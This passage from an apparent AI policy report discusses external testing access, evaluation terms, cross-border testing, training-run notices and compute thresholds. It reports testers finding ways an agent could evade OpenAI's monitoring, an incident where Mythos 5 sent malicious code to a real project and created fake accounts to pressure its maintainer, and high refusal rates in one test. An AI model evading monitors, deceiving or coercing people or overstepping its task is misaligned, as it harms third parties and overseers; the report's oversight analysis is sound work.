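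Testers can learn from staff and documents which data the developer used, what its own tests found, what it changed afterwards, and whether its monitoring works. Experiments on the model can't settle these questions. But a tester who has only documents can't check the claims in them by experiment. A drafter should therefore list access to documents and access to the model separately, since neither includes the other.

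### METR's three weeks inside OpenAI

A company can give outside testers deep access to its internal systems. Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two people spent 21 July to 11 August 2026 testing the system that OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents for misbehaviour. One worked for METR, which evaluates frontier models, and the other for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation, as well as the monitoring system's instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

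The testers found several ways an agent could have avoided monitoring. No one could have discovered these by questioning ChatGPT, because the weaknesses were in the systems around the models. The work took only two testers three weeks, plus the time of the staff they interviewed.

The terms had limits. OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, and the public got a shorter account. The examination covered the system as it stood on 21 July and left out changes already under way. OpenAI has since said it patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). An agreement should give testers the right to check the repairs. In a separate investigation of OpenAI's agents, METR planned to spend two days on site but needed two more visits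 because the first data were incomplete. OpenAI agreed to those visits, but another developer might not.

### What developers have agreed to so far

Since August 2024, the American institute has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that give it access to major new models before and after release. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. According to the Center for AI Safety, the White House was not releasing the framework publicly, so other governments cannot judge how much weight to give a good result under it.

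Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on goodwill too. It cannot compel a company to share a model without new legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Stan reported that Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 while the White House's September request to withhold new models from the institute was in force. The White House wanted to secure American systems first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). AISI got its access back after 17 days. Voluntary access has still allowed AISI to identify dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI disclaims any wish to "mandate requirements for frontier developers".

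The European Union has the firmest terms. A developer that follows the Code of Practice must bring in qualified independent evaluators before release, unless its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process or it searches early and finds nobody suitable. The Code suggests that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations. After release, the developer must give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning. The Code is voluntary, but under the AI Act the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, demand access that includes source code, and fine a developer that refuses. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

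The International Network's joint exercises have tested the institutes' methods more than developers' willingness to give access. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, made-up answers and use of several languages, and found that small differences in method could change the results. A second exercise in early 2025 compared two models' safeguards in ten languages, and a third that year tested agents. The models in the first two exercises had downloadable weights, so the institutes could test them without the developers' agreement. The exercises are good evidence that institutes can learn to test models consistently, but they don't show that a company would give ten governments access to an unreleased model.

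Developers have also tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's released models, with some outer safeguards switched off, and published the results. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI reported that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, favours such exercises because they expose blind spots specific to one company, but warns that fear of antitrust law may discourage them. AI companies were discussing audits of each other again in September 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Competitors have the skills and equipment for this work, but knowing that they may be tested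 in return could make them lenient.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for a legal requirement that governments test models at "the true frontier" before release. Qualified private evaluators would also assess these models, and scrutiny would increase with risk. Governments would decide on requirements and oversight, though Microsoft wants industry's expertise involved from the start. Large developers rarely ask for mandatory government testing, but this requirement would cover only "frontier-defining" models, and so only a few companies at a time.

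| Arrangement | Models and timing | Access | Can a developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agreements | Major new models of the companies that signed, before and after release | Details not public | Yes |
| UK testing | Leading developers' models, before release | Varies; some tests with safety filters off | Yes |
| EU Code and AI Act | Models with systemic risk, before and after release | Under the Code, includes reasoning and the version with fewest safeguards | It can decline the Code, but not a Commission demand under the Act |
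| Network's first two joint exercises | Models already released | Downloadable weights | It had no need to consent |
| Anthropic-OpenAI cross-test | Models already released | Questions, with some outer safeguards off | Yes |
| METR at OpenAI | Monitoring of internal agents | Code, settings, documents and staff | Yes |
| Microsoft's proposal | Frontier-defining models, before release | For governments to set | No |

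### The terms a condition must fix

**Which models.** In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. That made sense for a small staff, but a developer can dispute whether its next model will qualify. A shared condition could cover every model above a compute threshold, plus any smaller one that performs as well as a covered model on agreed tests. It should also cover major updates, because a developer can make a model much more capable by giving it new tools or further training.

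**Internal use.** The Hugging Face break-in showed that a test just before release can come too late, and AISI observes that risks now emerge during development. The condition should therefore require a short test before a developer gives a model wide access to its internal systems, and a full test before release. To keep the first test short, testers could follow the French institute's approach of starting with lightweight checks and going deeper only where those find something.

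Suppose testers need four weeks, the developer needs two to fix what they find, and the testers need one more to check the fixes. The developer has to hand over the model seven weeks before release. If it hands the model over only ten days before, the testers will skip their slowest tests or deliver the results after the company has committed to a launch date. Seven weeks is a substantial delay when open-weight models are only four to seven months behind. Testers could save some of that time by starting on an earlier version and then testing only what has changed.

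A developer that chooses its own tester can pick a lenient one, and testers have a reason to be lenient if they depend on the developer's fees. Companies pay their financial auditors too, which creates the same problem, but American law restricts conflicts of interest and a public board sets auditing standards. AI developers could pay into a common fund, and the technical safety body could assign testers from an accredited list. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for British testing firms and that the UK's national accreditation service certify the firms that meet them. Few firms can test frontier models, so some testers will have worked for the developer before, and they should at least disclose this.

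When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. A developer needs a chance to remove trade secrets and instructions that would help an attacker, but it doesn't need a veto over the conclusions. A fair rule would give the developer 15 days to mark such passages and have a referee settle any disagreement. The public report should always state how much access the testers had, how long they had it and what the developer refused to show them, because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a result is hard to interpret without this information.

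Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer can usually release a model despite an alarming test report. The two sides should therefore agree on the consequences of a bad result before the test, when neither knows who will benefit. France's institute similarly says that evaluators should know which decision their work will inform and what results would change it. A fixable weakness might call for a repair and a retest, while a dangerous ability behind weak safeguards should delay release until the safeguards hold. Microsoft suggests that laws give governments graduated powers, from demanding more information, testing or safeguards to restricting computing power. The developer should be able to ask for a second tester but should not release the model while that tester works.

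### Safety rules for the testers

Testers can cause incidents themselves. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (AISI, 2026). AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI found no real-world harm.

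The test conditions explain part of this. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) lists the contributing factors that AISI identified. The instructions did not specifically rule out using the open internet or deceiving people, the test had no real-time monitoring, and the task was nearly impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards unusual methods. The testers chose these conditions, but that does not excuse the models. AISI recorded 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

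Testers can't make testing safer simply by doing fewer runs, because rare behaviour takes many runs to find. If every run had carried the same risk, a tester who ran the challenge only ten times would have had about a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But each additional run also gives an agent another chance to reach something outside the test.

AISI suspended its riskiest cybersecurity tests and made three changes, described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests in real time, and redesigned tests and their environments on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. Australia's government has since issued guidance for anyone running such tests, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026). The guidance advises organisations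 to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, give the agent only short-lived credentials, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying on prompts or a model's own safeguards to control the risk.

A testing condition should require testers to follow rules like these to be accredited. Only testers who can isolate a model from outside systems, monitor it continuously and stop it immediately should receive a version without safeguards. If a test needs internet access, someone other than the person running it should approve the exception.

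If a law requires a particular institute to test a model before release and that institute stops testing, as AISI did for two months, the developer either waits indefinitely or releases the model untested. The condition therefore needs to name a substitute tester.

### Testing across borders

If each of the International Network's ten members tested every frontier model itself, developers would have to deal with ten sets of testers, and a model without safeguards might run in ten places it could escape from. Members can avoid most of this duplication by sending testers to the developer, sharing a private tester or accepting each other's results.

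Foreign testers working at the developer's site would give other governments the strongest assurance, because their own people would see the model and choose the questions. The model's parameters would stay on site. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. But the host government has to consent, and a government that hesitates to share models even with a close ally's institute is unlikely to invite in a rival's experts, who would learn a good deal about how the company works even if they copied nothing. Nuclear safeguards agreements let a state reject individual inspectors. A similar right would make visits easier to accept, as long as the host could not reject everyone.

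A private tester that both countries trust avoids the embarrassment of admitting foreign officials, and METR's work at OpenAI shows that a company may open its code to such a tester. It could also serve small countries that have no institute of their own. But it would struggle with the most sensitive tests, because it may have neither the clearance nor the data to judge whether a model's advice on a weapon is correct. AISI argued for government testing in 2024 on the grounds that state evaluators can bring national security information and expertise to their work. Neutrality is another problem, since an American non-profit might satisfy Britain and Canada, but China would have little reason to regard it as neutral. A group with staff and funding from both countries might do better, if both governments let it hire the people it needed.

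Mutual recognition would be the easiest of the three options. The developer's home country would test the model and the other countries would accept the result, so no model or inspector would cross a border. Microsoft supports recognition where requirements and methods are equivalent, and wants governments to prepare for it with compatible test specifications, common qualifications for evaluators and joint exercises. The Network has begun that work, and several national institutes already use AISI's free testing software, Inspect.

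When countries recognise each other's test results, one regulator's mistakes also spread to the others. Aviation authorities around the world relied heavily on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China and the European Union grounded the model before the United States did, and the European regulator carried out its own review before letting it fly again. An AI agreement should likewise let a country repeat part of a test, and reject a result if it gives reasons. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, countries recognise each other's security certificates for computer products, but limit their exposure by accepting certificates automatically only up to a certain level of assurance.

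For countries that already cooperate closely, the best arrangement is probably to accept each other's routine test results and send observers for the few tests that could block a release. The observers would watch the home institute run the tests, see the full logs and choose some of the test questions on the day. This costs far less than a complete second test, and it makes it hard for a government to approve a national company's product without proper scrutiny. The shared private tester would serve developers whose country has no capable institute, and would take over when an institute has to stop testing.

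This would not work yet between the United States and China, which also have unequal access to each other's models. Many leading Chinese models have open weights, so American testers can examine them after release without permission, as the American institute did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. Chinese testers can only query the closed American models, if they have access at all. Washington would therefore gain less than Beijing from an agreement on access to released models. A fairer start would be for both countries to test the same open-weight model separately and compare their methods and scores. Neither would have to reveal an unreleased model, and each would learn whether it can trust the other's results.

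## Requiring notice before a large training run

One reason to require advance notice of large training runs is that outside testers can prepare only for models they know are coming. The European Union comes closest to requiring this today, but its deadline for notice can fall after training has begun.

### What a notice is for

Without advance notice, most governments first hear of a new model when its developer announces it. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) suggests how governments could use an earlier warning. Cybersecurity agencies could help protect the training run from spies and saboteurs, police could prepare for criminal misuse, and schools and retraining services could plan for the model's effects.

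A notice also lets testers book staff and equipment. Suppose a developer files notice on 30 January for a 90-day training run that starts on 1 March and ends on 30 May. The testers then have four months before training ends to build tests for whatever they expect based on the notice. If testing and repairs take seven weeks, as in the earlier example, the developer can release the model on 18 July.

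Filing early also puts the developer's predictions on record before anyone knows the results. Medical researchers register clinical trials, stating in advance which outcome they will measure, partly so that they can't pick a more flattering one afterwards. A developer could likewise record how good it expects a model to be at hacking or biology. If its models repeatedly turn out much more capable than it predicted, its safety plans for the next one deserve less trust.

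Developers can usually estimate from small runs how well a larger model will predict text, but not which new abilities will come with the improvement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when OpenAI published its text-prediction scores in November 2026, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that nobody had foreseen which abilities would appear at which score. The forecasts in a notice should therefore be ranges, and a wrong forecast should not count as a breach. If it did, developers would give ranges so wide that no result could fall outside them. This allowance should not extend to dates and chip numbers, because the developer controls them.

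### Notice and approval

A developer that has to give notice of a training run still decides whether to train, and may start on the date it gave even if the recipients object. An approval rule lets someone else delay or forbid the run. Governments have accepted notice without approval for far more dangerous activities. Since 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have had an agreement to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, and neither can veto the other's launch.

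Some proposals described as reporting requirements are really approval systems. One is *Article IV* of the draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Countries would report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to an international agency before it starts, submit all the training code, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency didn't respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead, but the agency could extend that period as often as it liked, subject to appeal. It could also demand copies of the model during training and order a pause. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. The agency would tell other members about a declared run only if it found a violation, so the reports would not serve as a warning to anyone else.

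Proposals for national registries are milder, but they apply later in a model's life. *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly, 2023) proposes that developers confidentially report each large model's size, training methods, data and known capabilities to their government. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) also sets the deadline at public deployment, and rules out licences and mandatory standards. A registry with that deadline might not yet list a model that causes harm during internal testing, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

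A developer may suspect that notice is a first step towards licensing. The suspicion has some basis, since Hadfield and colleagues call registration "an important foundational step" for cases where governments later want licences. A government may also doubt that notice is useful if it can't act on an alarming one.

Notice is a better starting point than approval for an international condition. If members had to approve each other's runs, a government could delay a rival's run by asking for more time, and the international body would share the blame for any approved model that did harm. Members could instead have the right to ask questions, which the developer would have to answer before starting the run. Any power to stop the run would stay with the developer's own government.

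### The eight items in a notice

Belfield lists eight kinds of information that a company could share before a frontier run, all of which it will already have. Writing them down costs little compared with the run, but a company could lose much more by sharing some than others. Belfield discusses the risks of each item without ranking them. The table in this report orders them from least to most sensitive, with suggested recipients for each in the last column.

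| Item | Why recipients want it | What a company may fear | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned evaluations: which internal and outside teams, with what resources and how many weeks | Testers can prepare, and anyone can later check whether the tests took place | Very little, since companies publish this after training | Public |
| Expected start and end dates | Scheduling tests and help with security | Competitors can guess the release date | Members, in confidence |
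| Expected compute | Shows whether a legal threshold applies; helps to predict capability | Reveals costs | Members, in confidence |
| Expected capabilities and risk level | Preparing for new dangers | Competitors learn what is coming | Members, in confidence |
| Description of the training data | Biological data, for example, may give a model dangerous skills | Loss of an advantage; copyright lawsuits | Members, as answers to a few set questions |
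| How the company will monitor the run | Reassurance that it will notice surprises | Weak points that an attacker could use | Home government and testers |
| Location, owner, power source and capacity of the computing cluster | Protecting the site; knowing who is responsible | Sabotage, and disclosure of costs | Home government |
| Physical, staff and cyber security | Judging whether a thief could steal the model | A guide for the thief | Home government; the public learns only whether the company meets its standard |

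The cluster's location may not stay secret for long. Belfield notes that a site drawing a gigawatt of power makes economic sense only for frontier training, and that satellites can often see its gas turbines or grid connection. A list matching each site to a particular run would still help a saboteur, so the home government should hold it.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers give details of current and upcoming runs only to governments. They would also share information on risks with independent experts, and with other developers that share their own. Kolt and colleagues ask for more technical detail than Belfield does, including the model's architecture and the reward functions used to train it. An international notice can omit those details, because a foreign government doesn't need them to schedule a test.

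Several items in the notice can be checked against each other, some with simple arithmetic. Larger runs need more data and usually produce more capable models, so Belfield suggests asking questions when the dates, compute, data and expected capability are inconsistent.

### Calculating training compute

A run's compute is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice (the utilisation), times the number of seconds. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 at 16-bit precision. It achieves 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

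100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Suppose another developer's notice declares 20,000 of the same chips, 30 days and 10^26 FLOP. Even at full speed, those chips could perform only 5.2 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. The developer either plans to use more chips or time than it declared, or has given the wrong compute figure. The notice should also state the numerical precision, since the same chip works about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

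A second formula can be used to check the amount of training data. For most language models, the compute used in the main training stage is about six times the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each word fragment) times the number of word fragments it trains on. A run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP on 50 trillion fragments therefore implies about a trillion active parameters. A developer that declares this much compute but describes a small model would need to explain the mismatch.

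### Compute thresholds and their legal status

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about their training of powerful models, who held the weights, and the results of red-teaming. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences, as Kolt and colleagues describe. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover runs planned for the next six months, which would have given the government true advance notice. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the proposed rule never took effect.

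The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 tell providers to estimate their compute before the main run, so many should know early that they will have to notify. But the notification only has to show that the model meets the condition, and can leave out the dates, security measures and planned tests on Belfield's list.

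The last column below shows how long the 100,000 chips from the example would need to reach each threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | Duty | Status | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10^26 FLOP | Report training activities to the government | Revoked in January 2025 | 29 days |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | 10^26 | Report incidents and publish safety frameworks; no notice of training | California's in force; the others from January 2027 | 29 days |
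| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify within two weeks | In force | 2.9 days |
| Draft treaty, upper limit | 10^24 | Do not train | Proposal only | 7 hours |
| Draft treaty, lower limit | 10^22 | Report, then wait for approval | Proposal only | 4 minutes |

A developer that decided at short notice to train on this cluster could pass the EU's threshold and keep training for more than a week before its notification was due. The draft treaty has no such gap, but it covers far more people. Sixteen of the same chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so many university groups would have to file.

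Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. Under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, states announce exercises of at least 9,000 troops 42 days ahead and invite foreign observers once the number reaches 13,000. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, although Western governments expected several times as many. A developer might similarly plan a training run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations to stay under a threshold of 10^26. Drafters can reduce this incentive by asking for a one-line notice at a tenth of the threshold and a full notice above the threshold, though detecting unannounced runs is a separate problem.

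### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. The research group Epoch AI explains how to make such an estimate: measure how capabilities have risen over time, then use data on each model's training compute to separate the effect of more compute from that of better software. If the sixfold rate continues, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP now becomes much easier to reach:

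| | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Time on 100,000 chips | 29 days | 5 days | 19 hours |
| Chips needed to finish in 29 days | 100,000 | 17,000 | 2,800 |

The training compute needed for the same capability would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 15 months. Even if it fell only threefold a year, it would be down to 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, slightly above the threshold.

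Evidence suggests that thresholds of 10^26 operations already miss important models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most Claude models released that year had taken under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A post on the forum LessWrong reports a clarification that the figure includes training after the main run, and calls it bad news for international agreements that rely on compute (backslashN 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may still exceed 10^26. Nesov had guessed that some earlier Claude models took three times that amount, and revised the guess downwards.

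Under the three American state laws, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. A notice rule with the same threshold would have missed most of one leading developer's releases in 2026. Another argument for requiring notices is that outside estimates of training compute are inexact, so governments that rely on them may not know which runs exceed a threshold.

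If members divide the threshold by six each year to keep covering one dangerous capability, within two years it will apply to anyone with 2,800 chips, and the office that receives the notices will have many more to read. If members only want to watch the frontier, they could keep the threshold high or even raise it, but a dangerous capability would then spread to smaller developers without any notice. Drafters have to choose between these aims or write a separate rule for each. Either way, someone needs the power to change the threshold without a new treaty. The European Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act, and the draft treaty gives its technical secretariat a similar power.

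### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Developers train a frontier model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the developer's software rewards good results. Suppose pre-training takes 7 × 10^25 FLOP and reinforcement learning another 5 × 10^25, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. A rule that requires notice only when a single run reaches 10^26 FLOP would not cover this model, because each stage falls below the threshold.

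California's SB 53 avoids this by adding the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to that of the original run, and the EU also counts cumulatively. The draft treaty instead sets a separate limit of 10^23 for training after the main run, a tenth of its limit for whole runs. A cumulative count is simpler, but when pre-training starts, the developer may not know how much reinforcement learning it will do. It should file notice before the stage that will take the total over the threshold, if it has not already filed.

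Compute is harder to count when a model is made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model, the student, to imitate the answers of a larger one, the teacher. If the teacher took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the student takes 2 × 10^24, the student may match the teacher on some tasks with less than 1% of the compute. The student's own total is therefore a poor guide to what it can do. Adding the teacher's whole total would overcount, since a great deal of training text now comes from other models. The Commission's guidelines take a middle course by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

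An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. A notice rule could do the same, but it would have to bind the developer of the distilled model, because the frontier model's developer may not know about the distillation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect Chinese companies to distil from American models, and an American company can't file a notice for them.

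### When to file, and what to do when plans change

Thirty days before the start of a run is a reasonable deadline for notice. By then a developer has normally reserved its chips and chosen most of its data, so the notice can describe a largely firm plan. Thirty days also leaves time for a round of questions. A government that wants to help secure the site needs to know much earlier, but it can learn about a new cluster from the construction project.

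Plans often change after that. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). His disclosure was a voluntary version of part of a notice, and it shows that a company in a close race can publish the timing of a run when it wants to. Also in November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that their company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

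Some runs have no clear end. Nesov thinks that both companies are probably continuing to pre-train existing models, so that one model grows out of another. A notice should therefore follow the model and its descendants, with a running total, instead of treating each run as a separate event. The developer would send an update within a week if it

- moves the start by more than two weeks, or pauses for that long;
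- expects to exceed the declared compute by more than a quarter;
- adds a type of data that the notice asked about, such as biological sequences;
- moves the run to another cluster; or
- finds during training that the model has passed the capability range it predicted.

The last of these is the most urgent, and a developer should report it within 72 hours. After training, a closing notice would give the actual dates, compute and test results next to the predictions.

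### Looking at the developer instead of the run

Compute is a useful trigger because a developer knows it before training, but other triggers avoid some of its faults. The simplest is revenue, which the American state laws already use to identify "large" developers, with a threshold of $500 million a year. A revenue rule does not need updating as algorithms improve, and it could cover every run a company makes, including reinforcement learning and distillation. However, it misses new companies with billions from investors but few customers, as well as government laboratories.

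A company's total compute is a better measure of size than the compute used in a single run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log everything their chips do and publish how much compute goes to each kind of work. In their illustration, an unrestricted company spends 66% of its compute on research that advances capabilities. They aim to slow that research, but the same log could be used to determine who has to give notice. A company that spends 66% of the 100,000-chip cluster on research for 90 days performs about 2 × 10^26 operations. It could divide these among five runs of 4 × 10^25 and keep each run below a threshold of 10^26, but a threshold for the company's total would still apply.

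The difficulty is deciding what counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to count doubtful work as capabilities research, so that companies gain less by relabelling it, and to ignore work that uses little compute. Dean and Larsen admit that a determined company could defeat their basic method, but they think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That is much more auditing than a notice rule normally needs, although companies also have less reason to cheat on a notice rule than on a limit on research.

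Measured capability is closest to what governments care about, but a model can't be tested before it exists, so the rule would have to rely on the developer's previous model. If that model scored close to the best in the world on agreed tests, the developer would have to give notice of its next large run. Lifland and colleagues suggest a combined index of many benchmarks, preferably including some private ones so that companies can't train for them. This trigger would miss a developer's first model, and a company might withhold its best model from testing, so a second trigger is also needed.

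### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should track how well a model predicts text, because most of its abilities come from learning to do this. At each step the model assigns a probability to the word fragment, or token, that actually comes next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better prediction. A loss of 0.76 gives a perplexity of about 2.1, which means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

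Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. This plan is stricter than a notice rule because it requires developers to stop at agreed points. But a notice rule could use the same measure and cover any run that the developer expects to fall below a certain loss.

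Basing a notice requirement on perplexity has two advantages over basing it on compute. Perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, so a threshold would not go out of date in the same way. Developers can also forecast it fairly well before a run, which makes it a good prediction to put on record. Tracking it can also reveal a change in the pace of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

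Kaplan welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. His first objection was that loss ignores reinforcement learning and so misses much of what makes a model capable. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's figures give OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's own data also show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A perplexity trigger would have missed most of the progress between them.

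Kaplan's second objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be a more dangerous way to improve a model. A notice requirement creates less of this pressure because it does not stop anyone from training, though a developer that wanted to avoid filing would still have a reason to switch to reinforcement learning.

The third is that the measure is easy to game. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), argues that a developer could probably worsen its model's perplexity without much harm to the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that this is easy to do on a known data set, but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to game.

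Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure it on their own private code and divide text into tokens differently. If two equally good models each have a total loss of 1,170 on the same passage, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.65. The second model then appears to have passed Pachocki's danger zone, while the first appears far from it. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this discrepancy. An outside evaluator could also keep a set of unpublished text and run every model on it, which would solve the problem of private data and prevent much of the gaming. There is no comparable fix for the omission of reinforcement learning.

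| Trigger | Known before training? | Covers reinforcement learning and distillation? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of a single run | Yes | No | Goes out of date; easy to split |
| Cumulative compute of a model | Mostly | The first fully, the second in part | Goes out of date |
| Revenue | Yes | Yes | Misses new companies and government laboratories |
| Total research compute | Yes | Yes | Hard to classify and audit |
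| Capability of the previous model | Yes | Yes | Misses a developer's first model |
| Perplexity | As a forecast | No | Ignores everything after pre-training |

### Combining the triggers

Because these weaknesses differ, two or three triggers together work better than any one. A drafter could first decide which developers to cover, then use compute only to decide which runs need a full notice. A company or state laboratory would be covered if its research compute over the past year exceeded an agreed total, if its latest model came close to the best on agreed tests, or if it planned to train a model using more than 10^25 FLOP. The last condition would cover a new developer with no record.

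Each quarter, covered developers would send their government a short schedule of planned training. They would file a full notice for any model they expected to beat their current best, or that would use more than a tenth of the compute of their largest model so far. With sixfold yearly gains in training efficiency, a tenth of the compute achieves the same capability after about 15 months, so members should review that fraction every year. Developers would forecast the model's perplexity in the full notice and report the result in the closing notice, but perplexity would not determine who has to file.

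Under this rule, a developer that trained a leading model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP would have to give notice, although the American state laws would not count that model as a frontier model. A university group training a model with 10^22 FLOP would not have to file anything.

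## Checking that no large training run goes undeclared

Notices need checking because a developer could understate a training run or train a model without filing a notice. An understated run is easier to check, because inspectors know where the chips are, when they ran and what they were supposed to produce. For an undeclared run, inspectors have no site, date or developer to start from.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the search for undeclared runs into two tasks. Inspectors must account for everything that known data centres did, and they must confirm that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. The split matters because most of the verification technology works only at sites that inspectors know about, and even a perfect record of activity at those sites would not reveal a hidden one.

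### How many chips a hidden run needs

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold, without telling anyone. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier example, does about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days, so the developer needs about 3,200 chips to finish in that time. If it owns 100,000 chips, those are 3.2% of its inventory, and a chip count that could be wrong by 5% cannot show whether they are missing.

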